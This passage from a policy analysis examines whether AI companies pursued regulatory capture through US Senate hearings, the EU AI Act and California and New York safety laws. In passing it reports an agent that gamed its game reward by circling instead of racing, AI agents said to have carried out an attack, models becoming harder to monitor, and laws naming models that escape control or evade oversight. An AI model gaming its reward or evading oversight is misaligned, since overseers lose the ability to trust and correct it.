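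Hassabis told CNBC he disagreed with most of LeCun's remarks. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. This is a good answer to the claim that the companies invented the fear, but it does not answer LeCun, whose argument is just as strong if Hinton is sincere. In Yandle's terms, LeCun was calling the researchers Baptists, who support regulation out of conviction, and the company heads bootleggers, who support it because they profit from it.

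LeCun's charge therefore depends on what the companies wanted done about open models. Altman had asked senators more than once to leave open-source developers alone below the licensing threshold, and the open models of 2023 were weaker than GPT-4. But an open-weight developer that caught up would have crossed the threshold, and revoking its licence would not have retrieved the weights. Altman said in his written statement that OpenAI kept its own weights private partly to protect its intellectual property and partly to monitor misuse. A rule favouring models that the developer can monitor would have suited OpenAI's existing business. That gives OpenAI a motive, but the strict test of capture requires more than a motive. The clearest call that year to stop publishing large models came from Bengio, who ran an academic institute.

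### Carnegie's warning, three years on

O'Shaughnessy (2023) made a different criticism in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He argued that superintelligence was speculative and that politicians who focused on it would neglect existing problems. This argument did not depend on showing that anyone was lying.

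Several of O'Shaughnessy's reasons for doubt have not held up well. He thought that more data and computing power might stop producing better AI, and he took Altman's remark about not yet training the next model as a sign that developers needed new breakthroughs. He also expected the rising cost to be hard to sustain, especially if investors lost enthusiasm. But investors kept paying, and AI can now complete software tasks that are hours long rather than minutes. O'Shaughnessy credited AI's scientific discoveries to the scientists who had recast old problems in a form that suited AI, a view that is hard to maintain now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. He cited self-driving cars as a disappointing investment, but Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities.

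Other premises still hold. Trends are not guaranteed to continue, AI systems still make strange mistakes alongside their best work, and superintelligence has not arrived.

His three worries about policy depend on these premises to different degrees. One was that attention to superintelligence would crowd out present problems. He pointed out that the voluntary commitments the White House had just negotiated with AI companies applied only to models more powerful than any on the market. He also accused Altman of using hypothetical systems to avoid questions about privacy and copyright. The transcript supports the accusation on copyright but not on privacy. Altman would not promise Marsha Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee, that OpenAI would get musicians' consent before training on their songs, but he did say that people should be able to delete their data and keep it out of training.

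Another worry, raised by O'Shaughnessy, was that requiring a licence before a company could even train an advanced model would make it hard for small businesses and open-source projects to compete, with minimal benefits in return. The burden on small firms is the same whatever one thinks of superintelligence, but the benefit of licensing is larger if the danger is more likely. A reader persuaded by the progress since 2023 that the danger is more likely should therefore find this argument weaker than it was.

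He also feared that treating AI as an urgent security matter would move decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries are not represented. This objection would apply even if superintelligence were imminent.

### Who testified, and what senators repeated

Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined how far the industry shaped the senators' thinking. Leach analysed all six of the subcommittee's "Oversight of AI" hearings from 2023 and 2024, which contain 15 hours of testimony. She marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them by recurring theme.

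Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but her counts are inconsistent. Her methods section gives 21 witnesses, while her findings say that industry supplied "ten of sixteen". The appendix lists 21 people and labels eight of them (38%) simply as tech industry. Adding the five with a mixed or past industry connection raises the share to 62%. Those five include Bengio and Marcus, as well as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and Helen Toner, an academic with a past industry connection. Saunders and Toner both appeared at a hearing on insiders' perspectives. Counting such people as industry representatives is hard to justify. Industry was the largest group, but "overwhelmingly" overstates its share.

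She found that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in the service of American values. She calls the last belief AI nationalism. In her view, all three favour permissive rules because they make present harms seem worth accepting and restrictions seem futile or unpatriotic. The belief that superintelligence is imminent is not among them. Her study therefore supports the fear of weak regulation more than the fear of licences designed to exclude competitors.

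According to Leach, senators often repeated the industry's claims without the qualifiers. Altman had said in May that OpenAI's tools might "one day" help to cure cancer and that current systems could not do so. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". This is a fair example of a lost qualifier, but it does not show that Altman's testimony caused it, because Blumenthal had already spoken of the promise of curing cancer in his opening remarks in May, before any witness testified. Leach also pairs Booker's remark that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle with the same image from William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, but Booker spoke in May and Dally did not testify until September.

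At the July hearing, Blumenthal, who had read the witnesses' written testimony, opened by saying that "a number of you have put the timeline at 2 years" for the worst biological dangers, and added that it might be shorter. In the three opening statements that followed, only Amodei gave such a date. He said two to three years and called the risk substantial.

Leach, the paper's only author, mentions no second reader who coded the testimony independently, so it is unclear whether someone else would have found the same themes. She illustrates each belief with quotations but does not count how often it occurred or how often a witness challenged it. Some of her judgements are disputable. She writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power, yet Altman had proposed a licence that the government could revoke and Blumenthal had endorsed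 licensing. She also assumes that AI models can only copy existing knowledge, which makes many claims about their potential look like misunderstandings from the start.

### What became of the licence

Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law in September 2023 that included a licensing regime run by an independent body. The outline gave GPT-4 as an example of a model the regime would cover, which made it broader than what Altman had described to Hirono. Congress never passed the proposed law or any other AI licensing law.

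President Joe Biden acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 30 October 2023 that used a compute threshold but required companies to report to the government rather than obtain a licence. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to inform the government, explain how it protected the model's weights and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the order probably covered no chatbot then on sale. It was a trivial barrier to entry, because companies above the threshold did not have to wait for permission and start-ups below it had no obligations under it.

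The British summit on the most serious risks from AI opened two days later at Bletchley Park. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises what OpenAI told the organisers about its progress on its voluntary commitments and its plans for handling those risks. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a non-binding declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who had spoken publicly of the threat from superintelligence, had said the week before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test new models.

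Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. Fortune (2025) contrasted his 2023 testimony with his new call for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He called a requirement for government approval before release "disastrous" for America's lead in AI, according to the Washington Post, although he had asked for almost exactly that two years earlier.

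If OpenAI had wanted the licence mainly to keep out competitors, it should have wanted it more in 2025, when it had more of them, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap open-weight model had alarmed investors that January. But the licence had also become a greater burden for OpenAI. In 2023 it would have applied to models that, by Altman's account, did not yet exist. By 2025 OpenAI's next releases would have been among the first to need one. Safety is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI dropped the request, since Altman had justified the licence by the approach of AGI, and AGI was two years closer. Politics may explain some of it, because the new administration was hostile to such rules and asking for them would have gained OpenAI nothing. A company gives up little by proposing strict rules for products it does not yet sell, so the 2023 request is weak evidence of public spirit.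 OpenAI's later withdrawal of the request also counts against the theory that it was a plan to shut out rivals.

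## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

While the US Senate was debating whether to write a law on advanced AI, the EU already had a draft law, the AI Act, and companies were lobbying over its clauses. Journalists and campaigners have since obtained many of the companies' lobbying papers. In these, the companies mostly ask for lighter obligations, and they base their arguments on existing products and compliance costs rather than on superintelligence.

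### How the models came into the law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The draft regulated specific uses of AI. It banned a few, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and left most alone. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added one later.

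Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a Brussels campaign group's hostile account of industry lobbying, traces how the rules developed. In late 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, the Council proposed extending some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the hard decisions to the Commission. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators went further, proposing to class any system that could write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. By June Parliament had replaced that idea with a separate category of "foundation models", whose developers would have to show the authorities the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

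The final Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, sets two levels of duties. Under Article 53, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators and give businesses that build on the model the information they need. It must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt from the documentation and information duties.

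The second level covers models with "systemic risk", which lose the open-source exemption. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong here if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. *Article 55* requires developers of all these models to test them, partly by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against hackers. Developers don't need a permit, so these rules are much lighter than the licence Altman described to the Senate.

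The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. GPT-4 was probably above it, and Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote just before Parliament's final vote that no other system in the world exceeded it. A start-up training a small model was therefore unlikely to reach the second level. Cheaper computing will change that unless the Commission raises the threshold, which Article 51 requires it to do when necessary. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

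### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft asked for

In June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made the company's lobbying public. Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials a year earlier, and in September 2022 the company sent officials a seven-page paper. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI asked lawmakers to scrap an amendment that would have classed generative AI as high-risk if people could mistake its text or pictures for human work. It also wanted to update models quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment, and to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

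The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption much like the one OpenAI wanted. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties group. But OpenAI's paper had not settled the matter, because six months after OpenAI sent it, Parliament's negotiators proposed their own high-risk label for text generators. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction as OpenAI, and Axel Voss, a German conservative in Parliament, objected that the label would catch many harmless activities. OpenAI's influence on the result cannot be separated from theirs.

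In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat. His warning can be reconciled with his support for licensing, since he wanted licences for future models and the EU's draft covered models that OpenAI was already selling.

The Swedish government released other companies' position papers to Corporate Europe Observatory under freedom of information rules. In September 2023 Google wanted the law to cover only the most capable models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent governments a 134-page table of its preferred wording.

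In October Microsoft argued that the law should cover only the most capable category of models. This would have exempted smaller competitors but covered GPT-4, made by a company in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have asked for the opposite. Google wanted negotiators to reject the special tier for advanced models, which it compared to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing the car.

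The companies had many chances to make these arguments. By the group's count, senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI between the start of 2023 and that autumn: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The count doesn't show whom the officials believed.

### Mistral and the revolt of November 2023

On 10 November 2023 several large countries, including France and Germany, asked the other negotiators to withdraw the rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives walked out, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Ten days later Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy had agreed on a joint paper. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of legal duties. Developers would have to publish information about their safety tests, but the three countries proposed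 no penalties for withholding it and suggested only that sanctions might come later, according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*.

The start-ups Aleph Alpha, in Germany, and Mistral, in France, had pressed for this. Mistral was only months old and released open-weight models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the law to regulate how models are used. He compared a language model to the programming language C, which nobody regulates just because people can write malware in it (quoted in Willison, 2023). The comparison is weak because a capable model, unlike C, can help a novice design malware.

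Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022. As a minister he had said that "we need more regulation", but by 2023 he was arguing that the Act would in effect prohibit European language models. He also held Mistral shares. Mistral's founders and Stanislas Polu of Dust, another start-up, were invited to dinner with Macron. Polu wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce it the next. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Aleph Alpha asked the government in lobbying papers to regulate applications but not models, a point the government took up.

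This is better evidence of influence than anything in the OpenAI case, because one of the people who had the influence described it himself. But France and Germany both wanted a national AI industry, so they might have resisted the rules even without the dinner.

Voss, who had opposed the broad high-risk label in March, now defended the narrower model rules. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) quotes him as writing, "We cannot close our eyes to the risks." Safety organisations also supported the rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute publicly criticised O for lobbying on his former ministerial portfolio. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, accused developers of warning regulators about great dangers while racing to build more dangerous models. European Digital Rights, which focuses on present harms, had thought even Parliament's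 version too weak. On 28 November, a group of AI experts told the German government that an Act that did not cover foundation models would be a historic failure.

The companies and their allies got some of what they wanted:

| Who asked | Request | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | Do not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default | They agreed, and wrote a separate chapter for these models. |
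| Microsoft, September 2023 | Remove references to independent experts | They required testing of the most advanced models, but Article 55 does not say that outsiders must do it. |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 | No duty to disclose copyrighted training material | They mostly refused. Developers must publish a summary of training content. |
| Microsoft, October 2023 | Cover only the most capable models | They put the heavier duties on those models and lighter ones on the rest. |
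| Google, October 2023 | No special tier for advanced models | They refused. |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes of conduct in place of legal duties | They refused, but let developers use a code to show that they comply with the law. |

Mensch afterwards called the Act "perfectly manageable". In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The suspicion rested mainly on the timing of the deal and on a journalist's report that the American companies had lobbied less towards the end of the negotiations. Those companies may have lobbied less simply because they noticed that Mistral wanted the same outcome.

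### Where loss of control appears

A few years before these negotiations, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed that the Commission's expert group on AI draw red lines around artificial general intelligence, but his colleagues did not take him seriously. By October 2023, negotiators were discussing a top tier for models whose capabilities "may not yet be fully understood".

In *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*, Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023) feared that regulatory capture would result from technology executives and researchers meeting regulators to warn of catastrophe while "proposing industry-friendly solutions". Corporate Europe Observatory similarly argued that existential risk gave companies political access and distracted officials from present harms. But its own documents show companies trying to shift duties from model developers to the businesses that use the models, while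 the organisations most worried about extreme dangers wanted to keep those duties on developers.

The Act never mentions superintelligence. The closest passage is Recital 110, in the preamble, which explains the law's purpose but imposes no duties. The recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk of models copying themselves or training other models, which is one ingredient of recursive self-improvement. It also lists biological weapons, hacking, discrimination and disinformation. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community, which is far short of human extinction. The rules would make sense even if superintelligence were 50 years away or never arrived.

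### Von der Leyen's two statements

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, made the boldest claims. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, she quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction, which Altman and Amodei had signed in May. ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, reported that she called for a global advisory panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel. She also offered AI start-ups free use of European supercomputers. Neither measure would have burdened anyone, so the warning did not serve to exclude competitors, though technology companies would have gained seats on the panel.

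On 20 May 2025, at a conference on the EU's budget, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. She was arguing for a more flexible budget, not for a rule about AI.

In an open letter that November, dozens of scientists asked her to retract the forecast, which they regarded as marketing. According to the letter, the Commission's evidence for it included statements by Altman, Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. This is the clearest case in Brussels of a senior official repeating the industry's timeline as her own. The forecast has held up well, at least for mathematics, where AI has since solved famous open problems. The scientists were still right that the Commission should not depend on the people selling the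 technology for its evidence, because an official who relies on them will be just as confident when they are wrong.

### The Code of Practice and the delays

The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, for models with systemic risk, names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Act mentions loss of control only in its preamble, but the Code makes assessing it a routine part of signatories' work. The AI Accountability Lab says that successive drafts weakened the Code until protections for human rights were optional, which gives some support to the complaint that extreme risks draw attention away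 from present ones.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, saying that the Code went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act.

That same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, Mensch among them, asked for a two-year pause in the Act, including its model rules. The Commission refused, and the model rules took effect on 2 August 2025. In November, however, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses. One official reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies needed. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies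 had missed two deadlines. Manufacturers also pushed for changes. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that Siemens called for an end to "double regulation" of industrial products and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backed looser rules for industrial AI.

Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, *AI Act* (2026). They came into force on 27 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendments delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. They did not roll back any rules already in force, so the duties on general-purpose models remained. They also gave new enforcement powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that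 supervises these models. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the model rules. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, describes an open letter from The Future Society and two other groups to the European Council, the body of EU national leaders. The groups urge the leaders to ensure full enforcement, so that the Commission's questions can lead to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They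 also point out that the rules are weakened by basing the most demanding duties on what developers declare about themselves.

### Which kind of capture

The companies pushed mainly for weaker rules, which counts against the barrier-to-entry version of the capture argument. The company that complained most effectively about costs was a start-up, and the final law puts its heaviest duties on the largest models.

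Corrosive capture describes the companies' aims much better. Large and small firms took the same side, as Carpenter and Moss would expect, with Google and SAP backing a position that Mistral had promoted. Whether they succeeded depends on which earlier text the final Act is compared with. It frees most models from the risk assessment required in Parliament's text of June 2023, but it adds a chapter of duties that the Commission's proposal of 2021 lacked. Corporate Europe Observatory treats Parliament's text as representing the public interest and so finds capture, while someone who shares Raposo's view of the Act could call the same lobbying a useful correction.

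The strict test also requires harm to the public, which depends partly on how dangerous the models are. On this point, events have strengthened the case for binding rules. If France, Germany and Italy had blocked those rules in November 2023, the Commission would probably have had to rely on the companies' goodwill when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic three years later.

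## California's safety bills and the charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic

Many of the leading American AI companies are based in California, so a state law there can work almost like a national one. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable if they failed to take reasonable care against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that mostly requires disclosure. Anthropic gave the first bill cautious support and openly backed the second. Two weeks after the signing, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

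### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The version that passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning (further training) a covered model. Biden's executive order had used the same compute threshold without the cost condition. A state agency could have changed the compute figure starting in 2027, while the dollar figure would have changed only with inflation.

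Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and it could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill required no permit, unlike the licensing system Altman had proposed.

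Only the state attorney general could sue developers for breaking these safety duties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30% for later violations. Those maximums were $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model, and $100 million and $300 million for a model with a billion-dollar training run. Developers could also owe damages. They were liable for harm only if they had broken one of their duties. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly came down to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That is a fair description of the paperwork, but the bill also banned risky releases.

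Open-weight developers feared the shutdown rule most, but the final text required them to shut down only the copies they controlled. They had a better objection to the release rule, which required developers to consider what modified copies of their models might do. If somebody fine-tuned a model for less than $10 million, the original developer was still responsible for having taken reasonable care.

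### Who supported SB 1047 and who opposed it

| Who | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Against | The bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Congress should write the rules, because AI affects national security. |
| Google | Against | California would become an unfavourable place to develop AI. |
| Meta | Against | The bill would endanger open-weight models that small businesses use, and relied on standards that did not exist yet. |
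| Anthropic, July 2024 | For, if amended | The state should hold companies responsible for catastrophes instead of policing their precautions beforehand, and did not need a new agency. |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Cautiously for | After amendments, the benefits probably outweighed the costs. |
| Elon Musk | For | Governments should regulate AI like any other technology that could endanger the public. |
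| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Start-ups could not bear the legal burden, and lawmakers should punish misuse instead of regulating models. |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | For | The risks were serious and the bill was the least that effective regulation required. |
| Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun | Against | The bill would hurt open-source development and research, and the law should govern uses of AI. |

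Supporters relied on forecasts of AI misuse rather than superintelligence. Anthropic told Newsom in August that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote in September that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack infrastructure. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* quotes Wiener's more modest argument that the bill codified commitments large companies had already made.

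Opponents used the other two arguments, AI's promise and the race with rival countries. OpenAI wrote about California's AI economy and national security. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued the firm's case. He called the safety concerns "largely science fiction" and compared the bill to "asymmetric warfare against ourselves" while rival countries pressed ahead. A model acting on its own is no longer fictional, because OpenAI's own agents carried out an attack in 2026.

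Midha also called the bill "blatant regulatory capture". He was writing in June, about an earlier draft, and expected large companies to use their lawyers and lobbyists to shape its definitions. He asked, for example, whether the cost of training included salaries and data. The final text counted only computation, at cloud prices. He also thought the $100 million condition, like a fixed compute threshold, would gradually catch smaller developers. But a model had to meet both the compute and cost conditions, so cheaper computing could not by itself have brought small developers under the law.

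The companies that were supposed to benefit from this capture opposed the bill. Even OpenAI opposed it, though Altman had asked for stricter regulation 15 months earlier. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any particular provision.

Some of the people involved also had financial interests. Li had co-founded World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm sponsored the bill. He had also co-founded a company that tests AI models, but gave up his stake after critics said the company would profit from mandatory audits.

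In August Wiener adopted several of Anthropic's requests. He dropped the proposed regulatory division and criminal penalties for lying to it, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. The bill kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models, whose members could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

### Newsom's veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

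In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve", agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and thought California might have to act alone. But he objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

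Taken literally, the first objection implies that the rules should extend to smaller developers, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about capture. The gap it identifies is real, because officials could not have used SB 1047 against a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Yet Newsom accepted the same gap a year later in SB 53, which suggests that he was more troubled by how heavy the duties were than by the threshold.

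His second objection resembles Midha's argument that lawmakers should regulate high-risk applications instead of models. The Los Angeles Times headlined its 2024 report *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, and Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A critic could see corrosive capture here, though a governor might want to protect a large local industry even without lobbying, and academics such as Li had made similar arguments. Senator Wiener replied in a statement that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

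### SB 53

Newsom had asked a group of experts to study the question. Its three leaders were Li, the Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who headed the Carnegie Endowment. Their report emphasised transparency. Wiener based his next bill partly on the report, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) drops SB 1047's ban on risky releases, its shutdown requirement, its annual audits, its checks on cloud customers and its liability for catastrophic harm. The main remaining duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and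 outsiders' role in them. It must also send the state summaries of any risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model might evade oversight. The internal-use provision matters if recursive self-improvement is near, because companies would use a model capable of it in their own research before selling it.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The listed causes include a model escaping its developer's control. The law does not mention superintelligence, and its findings state that advanced systems "could" pose extreme dangers.

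The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it".

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and industry pressure helped weaken it before it became final. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill originally covered models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, like SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency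 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a conflict between the technology industry's pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, mostly copies SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that it cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

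| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
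| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Polk's *New York joins California* adds that large developers must register with New York's Department of Financial Services and share the cost of administering the law. The state's new AI office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened registration on 10 November. A week later the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will not be able to request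 them (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026).

### Clark's essay and Sacks's accusation

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark thought AI was "a real and mysterious creature". He believed that AGI might arrive soon and saw no technical obstacles, though he gave no date. He wrote that AI was not yet improving itself but had reached the stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI".

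To explain his fear, Clark recalled an experiment from 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for a high score. The agent never finished the race because it earned more points if it kept circling back to the same high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and setting itself on fire. Clark argued that language models trained to be helpful have the same problem, since the reward only approximates what people want.

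Clark's requests to governments were mild by comparison. He told the audience that people worried about misaligned AI should "force us to publish details on this", and that companies should also share economic data and monitor harm to users' mental health. He wanted them to listen to unions and religious leaders before settling on policies. His prediction that a public crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" looks worse from Sacks's point of view.

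Sacks replied on X the next day. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as saying Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, accused safety groups of using one state to impose AI laws on the whole country. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported that Sacks later said Anthropic's real agenda was to bring in "Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states. This accusation differs from regulatory capture, because a company could pursue political aims through state law without gaining an advantage over its competitors.

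Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic had supported SB 53 only because Congress was slow, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. He compared transparency to food and medicine labels, and thought modest rules now might prevent a severe backlash like the one against nuclear power.

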